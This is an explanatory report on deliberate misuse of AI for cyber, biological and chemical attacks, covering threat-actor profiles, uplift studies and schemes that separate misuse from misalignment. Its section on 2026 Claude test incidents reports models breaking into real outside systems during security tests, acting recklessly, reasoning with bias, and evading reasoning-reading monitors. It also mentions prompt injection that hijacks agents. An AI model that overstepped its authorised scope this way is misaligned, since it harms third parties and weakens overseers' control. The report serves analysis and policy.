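# Deliberate misuse of AI for weapons and attacks, and whether policy should turn on capability or intent

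## What deliberate misuse of AI means

Deliberate misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when a person or group uses an AI system to cause harm on purpose. The systems at issue are mostly the general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding assistants. They can write software, answer graduate-level questions in biology and chemistry and, when developers set them up as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Almost all users have ordinary purposes, but a small number want help with an attack.

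This report covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and violence with conventional means such as guns, explosives or drones. It leaves out fraud, propaganda and surveillance, although they are also misuse.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped produce, defines malicious use in nearly the same way, as using something "to intentionally cause harm". It distinguishes this from malfunction, in which a system fails to work as its developer or user intended. Because the definition depends on intent to harm, asking a chatbot how a compound affects the body can be misuse if the person is planning a poisoning, but not if they are a toxicology student doing homework.

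Some attacks are connected to AI but fall outside the definition. In April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Four days earlier somebody had fired 13 rounds into the house of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the US Military Academy's Combating Terrorism Center, uses the two cases to argue that the study of misuse is incomplete because AI can create grievances that lead to political violence, whether or not the attacker uses it. That is a fair point about terrorism, but it is a separate problem from misuse, since better safeguards on a chatbot do little to reduce anger at data centres.

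### Who the threat actors are

A threat actor is a person, group or state body that attempts or plans such harm. The categories below are rough, and a real case may fit two of them.

| Threat actor | Usually wants | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Lone individual | To act on a grievance or an ideology | Training, money, equipment, colleagues who would spot a mistake |
| Criminal group | Money | Scientific staff, and any reason to do harm that does not pay |
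| Terrorist group | A political goal, territory, its own survival | Specialists, funds, a safe place to work |
| State service (intelligence or military) | Espionage, and a foothold in a rival's systems for use in a later conflict | Little in skill or money; it often needs to be able to deny its part |
| State-backed laboratory | A working weapon, or the option of building one | Varies by country: experience, controlled materials, secrecy |

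Motive strongly influences which attacks an actor will consider. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes criminals as seeking money and state groups as seeking espionage and early footholds, and the two call for different defences. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of secret sabotage of AI models, leaves criminal gangs off its list of main suspects because sabotage pays far less than ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay) or data theft. By the same reasoning, a gang that lives on ransoms has little use for a pathogen. The study rates terrorist organisations as moderately likely to attempt sabotage, but less likely than a state to succeed.

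Security services in Sweden and the United States currently worry most about lone attackers, the actors with the fewest resources. In its *Assessment of the terrorist threat in 2026* (2026), Sweden's security service, Säkerhetspolisen, names lone violent Islamists and right-wing extremists as the main terrorist threat to the country. American intelligence agencies also judged in 2026 that lone attackers were the most likely terrorist threat at home, as the radio station WFMD reported. The rows of the table can overlap, because actors can sometimes hire what they lack. According to the Swedish assessment, terrorist organisations and foreign states both turn to organised crime for weapons or deniability.

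AI developers have to imagine an attacker when they test their models for danger, and they imagine quite different ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compared the safety policies of twelve developers as of April 2026. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Amazon considers "a non-subject matter expert" in its policy. For cyberattacks, the start-up Magic pictured a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no particular attacker. This omission matters because finding that a model is safe in the hands of Amazon's non-expert does not show that it is safe in the hands of a trained microbiologist.

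Zhang would remedy this by describing every attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. The research organisation RAND had already built a similar five-tier scale for people who might steal the files that make up a trained model. It runs from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable state institutions, and its second tier is a single proficient person with a few weeks and up to $10,000. Zhang's attributes all describe what the attacker can do, not what the attacker wants. This omission is odd in a profile of an adversary, but it may be practical, because a tester can give an imaginary attacker a budget much more easily than a motive.

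### Capability times intent

Defence analysts have long put the two halves together by multiplying them. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traced the habit to page 94 of a 1958 article by J. David Singer on the Cold War arms race:

Threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Capability here means what the other side can do, and intent means what it is trying to do. The formula multiplies the two. In an invented example that scores each from 0 to 10, a national laboratory with superb equipment and no wish to hurt anyone has a capability of 9 and an intent of 0, so the product is 0. A furious man with no skills or money has a capability of 0 and an intent of 10, so his product is also 0. A group with a capability of 4 and an intent of 5 scores 20, which ranks it above both.

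Suppose a new tool adds 2 to everybody's capability. The laboratory's threat stays at 0, the group's rises from 20 to 30, and the furious man's rises from 0 to 20, where the group started. On this arithmetic, help for the unskilled deserves the most attention because it can create a threat where there was none.

A model sold to the public reaches all of these people at once. If a million users have an intent of 0 and ten have an intent of 5, giving everyone one more point of capability adds 50 to the total, all of it from those ten.

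Singer wrote "estimated" twice in the formula, but people who quote it tend to drop the word. If an analyst is certain that the middling group's capability is 4 but can only place its intent between 1 and 9, the threat could be anywhere from 4 to 36. A poor estimate of one factor makes the result unreliable, however carefully the analyst measured the other.

Capability and intent can change independently. Singer hoped to reduce capability by transferring weapons to the custody of the United Nations. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat ended because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell. Terrorism in 2026 provides examples of intent without matching capability, and of the reverse. According to the American assessment, Islamic State and al-Qaeda still intend to attack the United States but have lost much of their ability to mount complex operations. *Global Terrorism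 Threat Assessment 2026*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes armed groups, especially in Africa, that are growing stronger. Some may have no present plan to attack the American homeland, but CSIS sees little guarantee that this will last.

The formula is too crude to rely on heavily. Its scores have no unit, so a threat of 40 is not measurably twice a threat of 20. It also leaves out the victim's defences and the number of people an attack would hurt. It is useful for making sure that an analyst considers both capability and intent.

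### What a model adds: dual use and uplift

AI enters the formula mainly on the side of capability, and two ideas are necessary to say how.

Knowledge or a tool is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Software that searches for security flaws helps a network's owner fix them and an intruder exploit them. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that a drone that delivers parcels need not differ much from one that delivers explosives, and called AI dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is". The dangerous skill is often the one that a developer's customers pay for, and removing it from the model also takes it away from defenders and vaccine researchers.

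Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with the AI system than with the best alternative available without it. Suppose a novice completes 20 steps of a 100-step task with a search engine and a library, and 30 with a model. The uplift is 10 steps. If the novice could complete only 5 steps with no help, a tester who used that as the baseline might report a gain of 25, wrongly including 15 steps that the novice could have completed without the model. An expert who can already complete 95 steps may gain only one or two. Uplift therefore depends on the actor as well as the model, and a single figure for "the uplift of the model" is incomplete.

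Bengio and colleagues call this kind of experiment an uplift study. They use a related term, marginal risk, for the danger that a model's release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The baseline for both changes over time. Once last year's model is free to download, it becomes part of the best alternative, so this year's model may show only a small uplift over it even though the two together have helped the novice a great deal.

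The model's capability is separate from the actor's capability. A model may answer virology questions as well as a specialist does, while its user has no laboratory, materials or bench experience. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers, says that serious harm usually requires an attacker to complete many tasks, and that a model helps with only some of them. The attacker may still lack physical equipment or a means of delivery, and existing controls on dangerous materials may affect the outcome more than the model does. A cyberattack requires fewer steps because much of the work happens on a computer. A test of the model therefore measures only one contribution to the actor's capability, which is Singer's first factor.

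Intent here means the purpose of the person using the system. An AI system can also pursue something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, which researchers call misalignment. Writers on security sometimes group misalignment with deliberate misuse. *AI Integrity*, for instance, counts "misaligned AI agents" as threat actors alongside terrorist organisations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes automated attackers in its table of threat actors and gives their motive as "Whatever the operator's is". That entry is right for deliberate misuse, because a person chose the target even if software did all of the work afterwards.

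### The 2018 forecast

Much of this vocabulary reached AI policy through a report by Brundage and colleagues, which grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors came from 14 institutions (Cussins, 2018, *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*). They included academics at Oxford and Cambridge, a digital-rights campaigner, security researchers, and several OpenAI staff, among them Dario Amodei, who now runs the rival developer Anthropic. The report covered only intentional harm, and only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years.

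It predicted three changes if adequate defences did not appear first. Existing threats would expand, because AI systems do skilled work cheaply and are easy to copy. More actors could carry out attacks, each could attack more often, and minor targets would become worth the effort. The main example was the fraudulent email tailored to one victim, which used to take a person hours of research. New threats would also appear. Some would be beyond any human attacker, such as a swarm of drones with a separate flight path for each, and others would exploit weaknesses in AI systems themselves. Finally, the typical attack would become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace. The paper added that having a machine between attacker and victim may make some people more willing to attack, a psychological point that later discussion has rather neglected.

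The first prediction has the most support so far. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security (2026)* reviews the abuse reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish, and concludes that attackers mostly use language models to speed up work they were already doing and rarely for anything novel. Those reports cover only what the companies caught on their own services, and the pattern is changing. The first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model took place in July 2026. The forecast was also weak on biological weapons, which had no domain of their own. It sorted threats into digital, physical and political security, with drones and self-driving cars as the typical physical dangers. Bengio and colleagues now give biological and chemical weapons a shared section.

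Brundage and colleagues analysed the long-run balance between attackers and defenders but said they had not resolved which side would win. They expected any balance to be short-lived, and they expected people to be harder to protect from manipulation than computers from intrusion.

The question for a legislator or regulator is therefore whether a rule about AI should take effect because of what a system can do or because of what its user means to do. Law offers precedents for both. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by whether it showed, or could easily be modified to show, a high level of skill at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. That definition didn't require anyone to intend harm. Burglary law in many places does consider intent, so anyone may own a crowbar, but carrying it with the aim of breaking into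 a house is an offence.

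## How to tell deliberate misuse from accidents and misaligned AI

Unlike a crowbar, an AI agent can carry out a break-in that no person directed. It might break into a company's network because its user ordered it to, because it misread a harmless instruction, or because its training left it too willing to cut corners. The damage may look the same in each case, so we can tell whether an incident was misuse only by finding its cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes schemes that classify incidents by the harm they did from schemes that classify them by why they happened.

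### Four questions

An investigator can sort most cases by asking these questions in order:

1. Did a person want this harm? If nobody did, skip the next question.
2. Did the system do what that person wanted? If so, the harm is deliberate misuse. If it did some other damage, take that damage on to the next question.
3. Did the system act against its developer's wishes while it had the information to recognise this? If so, the harm is misalignment. If it lacked the information and nobody foresaw the result, the harm is a mistake.
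4. Could one person or one system have prevented the harm by behaving differently? If not, the harm is structural, meaning that it arose from many actors' choices and has no single culprit.

How a blackout is classified depends on its cause. If a saboteur tells an agent to shut down a power grid and it does, that is misuse. If a power company trains an agent to cut costs, and the agent skips safety checks and hides this from its supervisors, that is misalignment. If the agent overloads a transmission line because nobody told it that the line needed repair, that is a mistake. If a dozen power companies all run with thinner reserves because each fears that its rivals will undercut it, the resulting blackout is structural, since no company could have prevented it by keeping larger reserves on its own.

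The opening question doesn't depend on whether the system worked properly. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, instructs its coders to focus on the use that led to the harm, "not on whether the system worked". The study takes its terms from the European Union's AI Act, where "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is broader than deliberate misuse and includes predictable use outside the intended purpose by somebody who means no harm.

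The hardest question to settle is usually whether the system had the relevant information. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), defines misalignment as a system "knowingly" causing harm against its developer's intent. In the paper, a system knows something if the fact is present in the model or its training, even if the model cannot put it into words. Researchers might detect such a fact with a probe, a small program trained to read the model's internal activity. If a system jokes about death to a user at a funeral, and nobody told it about the funeral, the joke is a mistake rather than misalignment.

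The evidence needed to tell misaligned AI from an accident is often poor. When a coding agent deletes files without being asked, it may be pursuing a different goal or have misunderstood its instructions. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a search of public sources for AI systems pursuing hidden aims, used an automated classifier instructed to assume ordinary error when in doubt. That is a sensible default for now, but the study notes that error becomes a less plausible explanation as models get better at following instructions.

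### Three published schemes

In 2019, analysts mostly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm. They added a structural perspective, which looks at the incentives behind that step.

Their example was the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

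Shah and colleagues divide AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They chose these areas so that harms in the same area call for similar countermeasures. Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Their malfunctions category includes both unreliable systems and "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

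The table applies the three sets of definitions to the same cases.

| Case | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses a company's model to attack a power grid | Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use |
| A state service attacks a grid with a model it built for the purpose | Misuse | Not covered, because the developer wanted the harm | Malicious use |
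| An agent hides bad work from its supervisors | Accident | Misalignment | Malfunction |
| An agent overloads a line that it did not know was faulty | Accident | Mistake | Malfunction |
| Automation across the economy costs many people their jobs | Structure | Structural risk | Systemic risk |

The DeepMind definition excludes the state service because it requires misuse to go "against the intent of the developer". That condition suits a company planning its own safeguards, but it would be wrong for a legislator, who presumably cares about the attack regardless of who built the model. The four questions above leave that condition out.

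The DeepMind scheme's most useful addition is separating misalignment from mistakes. Greater capability should reduce mistakes, because the system understands more of its situation, but it may also make a misaligned system better at pursuing the wrong goal. Grouping both problems under a single heading, such as "accidents" or "malfunctions", obscures this difference.

The schemes also differ on which harms count as structural. On the DeepMind definition, a harm is structural only if changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. Leaving the car's automatic braking on would probably have prevented the Uber crash, so the crash is not structural under this definition. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat it as partly structural anyway, because the same career and market pressures would act on whoever did the job next. The DeepMind definition is better for labelling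 an incident, but the broader view is more useful for preventing another one. For AI agents, *How are AI agents used?* (2026) describes structural harms as mostly theoretical so far, while misuse and mistakes have already caused losses.

The boundaries are loose even within one classification scheme. The chapter on malicious use by Bengio and colleagues also discusses chatbots that foster psychological dependence without anybody intending it. They warn that the EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently from their report, to mean large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A pandemic that somebody caused with a model's help could therefore be a systemic risk under the Act and malicious use in their report.

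### The Claude test incidents of 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve hidden information from another machine. A misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet, although the prompts said they had no access. No prompt specified which systems were out of bounds. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, as is usual in such tests.

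Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and it gained access to several hundred rows of live data. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it could not abort its task.

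No user or tester wanted this harm. The testers wanted an attack, but only on machines that belonged to the exercise. That rules out misuse and leaves misalignment or a mistake. Anthropic has given both explanations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) judged the first three cases to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they encountered was simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) revised that view, saying the company had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It found two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

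Two experiments on Mythos 5 support the change. Researchers took the responses the model had received from outside systems during the incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of it. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system, while during the incident the model had clearly said so about only three, or roughly 1%. The researchers then reran the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and added evidence that the network was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45%. Telling it outright that the host was on the public internet did stop it from using that route, although in 22% of reruns it then looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

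By the DeepMind test, Mythos 5 had the information and its behaviour was misaligned. The case of Opus 4.7 is less clear. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Its behaviour looks partly like a mistake about permission, though Anthropic considers its failure to check reckless. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it kept attacking in most reruns. Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment of the January case.

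Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the assigned task or tried to conceal what it did. These are Anthropic's findings about its own products, and it has engaged METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. In every case, people had also made an ordinary mistake by not checking that the test environment was sealed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident that such a mistake cannot explain. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

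Now suppose a criminal had directed Mythos 5 at the same security company to sell its data. The record of the break-in might be almost identical, but this would be misuse because a person wanted the harm and used the system to cause it. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune on a real case, which Anthropic called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further operations by threat actors between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic disrupted these operations and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with the authorities, whereas the test incidents involved no attacker to report.

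### Hard cases

**An outsider hijacks somebody else's agent.** A web page can contain hidden text that changes an agent's goals. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists this risk among the causes of incidents. The user meant no harm and may be the victim, but the outsider did mean harm, so the case counts as misuse if the investigator considers the intent of everyone who could steer the system, not just the account holder. *How are AI agents used?* classes such cases as misuse and reports that criminals have manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Filtering what the agent reads or blocking the malicious site is a better remedy than suspending the user's account, which would punish the wrong person.

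**A user wants a small harm and causes a large one.** Suppose a man asks an agent to take a rival's website offline, and the agent disables the hosting company, which also serves a hospital. The website outage is misuse. He did not want the hospital outage, so it has to be classified separately. It is misalignment if the agent had the information to see the danger, and a mistake if it did not.

Krueger (2023) argues in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that "a known side-effect is not an accident", and criminal law in many countries likewise punishes some harms that a person foresaw but didn't want. Rob Bensinger, replying to Krueger, considered a more extreme case in which a man tries to become a dictator with an AI system he cannot control. Bensinger would call the result an accident, since the man's wishes make no difference to what the system does. Bensinger is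 right about the outcome, but that would be an odd reason to ignore the man, whose attempt was misuse whether or not it succeeded.

**An insider has legitimate access.** An employee whose job includes querying the customer database asks the company's agent to export it, then sells the file. Every access check succeeds, and the export is misuse only because of her purpose. The log of the agent's actions may reveal very little about purpose. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to free up storage space and deletes the production database. The paper calls this "capability misuse" if the agent was still trying to free up space, and "task drift" if it had adopted destruction as its objective. A resentful administrator could also order the same deletion. An investigator therefore needs the instructions as well as the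 log, and should not take "misuse" in a technical report to mean that a person wanted the harm.

### What depends on the answer

Shah and colleagues point out that societies prevent most severe deliberate harm by making it impossible, as when police intercept an attack, or unappealing, as when an attacker expects prison. The threat of prison has no effect on a model, and although a court can hold the company behind it responsible, changing its behavior takes training and oversight. In a replica of one of the Claude tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic cautiously attributes part of the improvement to changes in training.

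Responsibility can be hard to assign even among people. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe a "many hands" problem, in which one company makes the model, another builds the agent and a third deploys it. They also find that the EU's AI Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse of agents, whereas the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets out extensive measures against it.

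A wrong diagnosis can make things worse, because the remedies sometimes conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that reliably does what its user wants will do so for an attacker as well. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. Making a system more capable reduces mistakes but also gives an attacker a better tool.

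Some measures help whatever the cause. Securing a model's files protects them from thieves and makes it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself elsewhere. Hardening likely targets also helps against both, since the security company whose credentials leaked to Mythos 5 would have been just as exposed to a criminal. Monitoring is useful for both, but how well it works depends on what the monitor examines. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught behaviour like that in the test incidents. Some monitors that read the model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

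### The objection from mixed cases

Krueger, an AI researcher, objects to dividing AI catastrophes into accidents and misuse because neither word covers negligence. "Accident" suggests something unpredictable, but the developers may have ignored an obvious risk. The people responsible may also have only accepted some danger to others for a large benefit to themselves, without being the villains that "misuse" suggests.

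Other writers agree that few cases fit neatly into one category. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort risks by who bears primary responsibility, but expect most real ones to combine several causes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that loss of control can range from accidental to intentional, and could result from people deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system.

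Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's lead author, replied to Krueger that people do assign blame for accidents, as they did to Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes. Steven Byrnes, another researcher in the discussion, said that newcomers tend to assume somebody must have wanted any AI catastrophe, so there has to be some way to describe one that nobody wanted. The DeepMind paper says that its areas of risk overlap and do not cover everything. It gives the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help steal the system's own files. Shah and his colleagues would respond with the countermeasures for both misuse and misalignment, though they allow that some combinations may need their own measures.

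That handles mixed cases well, since an incident can carry two labels. It does not fully address the point about negligence, because none of the four questions covers who should have taken more care. A regulator has to ask that separately. In the Claude tests, the answer is Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, which left an internet connection open and did not monitor the runs closely enough to notice.

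## How to measure what a model adds to a biological or chemical attacker

A person can misuse a model and gain nothing from it, for instance by asking about a poison and getting information available in any library. Proof of misuse therefore doesn't show how much the model helped. That help is unusually hard to measure for biological and chemical weapons, because attacks are rare and staging one as an experiment would be unethical. Researchers measure substitutes for an attack instead, and much of the disagreement in this field is about how good those substitutes are.

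### How an uplift study works

An uplift study compares people who have a model with similar people who do not. Its designers choose an actor, a task, a comparison and an outcome, and each choice can change the result.

The actor is the kind of attacker that the study's participants represent. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company focuses on non-experts, a choice it made after consulting biodefence specialists.

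The test task has to resemble part of an attack without being one. Researchers may ask for a written plan, which experts grade, or for laboratory work that calls for similar skills but uses harmless materials. Both kinds of task leave out some part of a real attack, such as obtaining the materials or avoiding the police.

A comparison group does the same task without the model, usually with internet access. Researchers should assign participants to the two groups at random. If participants chose for themselves, the most motivated might all pick the model, and the researchers would mistake the effect of motivation for the effect of the model.

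Researchers should decide what counts as success (the outcome) before they see any results. Suppose 15 of 100 people with a model finish the task, compared with 10 of 100 without one. The gain is 5 percentage points, and the ratio of the success rates is 1.5. Chance alone could easily produce this difference, even though the ratio sounds large. When few participants succeed, a study needs a great many participants to detect anything but a very large effect.

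Testers also often switch off the model's safeguards, as in the Claude cybersecurity tests, so participants may get much more help from it than an ordinary customer could.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Regulators can answer only one of their questions with an uplift study. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024), a conference paper by researchers at Georgetown University and OpenAI, divides the assessment of malicious use into three stages.

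At the plausibility stage, testers ask whether a system can do the harmful thing even once. They mostly rely on red-teaming, in which experts probe the system as an adversary would. Success at harmless tasks close to the dangerous one may be enough evidence. Goldstein and Sastry suggest leaving a safety margin, because extra training or better tools can improve a model after its release. The main weakness of this stage is what they call the capability elicitation problem. When a model fails, testers cannot be sure whether it lacks the ability or would have succeeded with a better prompt. They cite a paper in which adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved a model's answers.

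The performance stage covers how well, how reliably and how cheaply the system does the job, compared with the alternatives. Goldstein and Sastry show why this matters with a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The exercise drew attention from policymakers and journalists, and people read it as evidence of uplift. But it showed only that uplift was plausible, because it did not test whether a search engine would have served the students as well.

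Observed use is what people actually do with the system. Investigators look at who uses it, for what, and how often. They might expect terrorists to ask a model about chemistry and find that they ask for help with scheduling, or that the chemistry questions come from a poorly resourced state. Past guesses have been wrong in this way. In the 1980s, American analysts feared that publishing encryption source code would let the Soviet Union into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to avoid detection.

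The framework helps decide which trials to run, since there is little point in paying for a trial of something a model cannot do once. It is less useful for deciding when to act against catastrophic weapons. A regulator can wait to learn about fraud from observed use, but it has to base decisions about pandemics on the earlier stages.

### How close each kind of evidence comes to an attack

The table ranks the main kinds of evidence from least to most direct. Goldstein and Sastry use a slightly different order, putting written tests in their performance stage, after expert probing.

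| Evidence | Can exaggerate the danger because | Can understate the danger because |
|---|---|---|
| Written test of the model | Answering questions is easier than doing the work, and the model may have seen the answers in training | Better prompts or added tools might raise the score |
| Expert probing | The expert knows what to ask and which answers to discard | Testers have limited time and may miss what the public later finds |
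| Randomised laboratory trial | The organisers supply the laboratory and materials | Small trials miss real effects, and newer models appear before publication |
| Observed use | A user may have gained nothing, or meant no harm | Capable attackers hide, and a developer cannot monitor open-weight models that others run |

Written tests give the most alarming results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compares models with people who have doctorates or equivalent experience. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models outperformed these experts on open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. But according to AISI, the experts averaged 48% on its chemistry questions and 38% on its biology questions. A model can score well above 38% and still be wrong too often to guide somebody who cannot spot the errors.

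Trials of written planning come a little closer because they involve people. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. People who had the internet and an unsafeguarded Claude 4 model scored much higher than people with the internet alone, and their plans contained far fewer critical failures. The news site Transformer reported a similar result from AISI in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. AISI's result is better evidence than experts' grades because AISI tested feasibility in a real laboratory.

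Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without models on a wider set of digital biology tasks. Scale AI, the company behind the study, describes ten tasks, the longest taking up to 13 hours. The organisers kept all the tasks on a computer to limit the risk of misuse, which is sensible but means the study did not test bench work.

The record of observed use, at the other end of the table, is short and mildly reassuring. Sir Ken McCallum, head of the British security service MI5, said in October 2026 that the AI-related outcome he feared in biology had not yet occurred, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). This kind of evidence is weak because attacks are rare. Even if the yearly chance of an attack had risen from 1% to 5%, there would still be about an 86% chance of three years passing without one.

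### The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues

Two earlier experiments, a 2023 comparison of written attack plans and an eight-person laboratory pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024, found no measurable uplift. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the first large laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which tested 153 people with very little laboratory experience.

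The participants, mostly undergraduates, spent 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use a model before the researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous answers. The other 76 had the internet alone, and the researchers blocked AI tools on the devices and the network.

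Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, with harmless stand-ins for anything dangerous. They received goals but no instructions, had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them. An industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. The researchers limited the room for bias by registering their main outcome, completion of the three central tasks, before the work began.

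Four of the 77 people with models achieved it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because only nine people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%, but both sets of estimates were too high. If models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the result as giving some confidence that there was no large effect.

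The secondary results instead favor the group with models, but none of them is strong. That group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. It did best at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, a gap that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, at 79.7% against 62.5%, but excluding everyone else weakens the protection against bias that random assignment provides. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, the group with models was ahead on 21.

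Hong and colleagues pooled the trial's tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that access to an AI model multiplies the success rate by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at roughly 86%. Because they had not planned this analysis in advance, it is weaker evidence than the main result. Still, the trial as a whole fits a modest benefit better than no benefit.

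How people used the models helps explain why the benefit was modest. Participants with models averaged 23 prompts a day, but those who used them more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, people with models lost some confidence in them, while people without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

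### What the trial cannot show

The trial's most obvious limit is the age of its models. Most dated from mid-2025, and one major new release arrived more than halfway through. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what happens once developers add better tools and interfaces.

The trial also excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, so it cannot show how much a model would help a trained scientist. Hong and colleagues suggest that an expert can judge a model's suggestions and ask better follow-up questions, so an expert could gain more than a novice. An expert could also gain less, if they already know what the model has to offer. The question is current, since CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) concerns people with scientific training.

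The organisers also made success easier than it would be in a real attack by providing a working laboratory and its supplies, splitting the work into separate tasks and simplifying some of them. But they made it harder by barring participants from studying at home, asking anybody for help or continuing after eight weeks, restrictions a determined attacker would not face. A 5% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how many would-be attackers could do the work. The comparison between the groups is more trustworthy than either group's rate alone.

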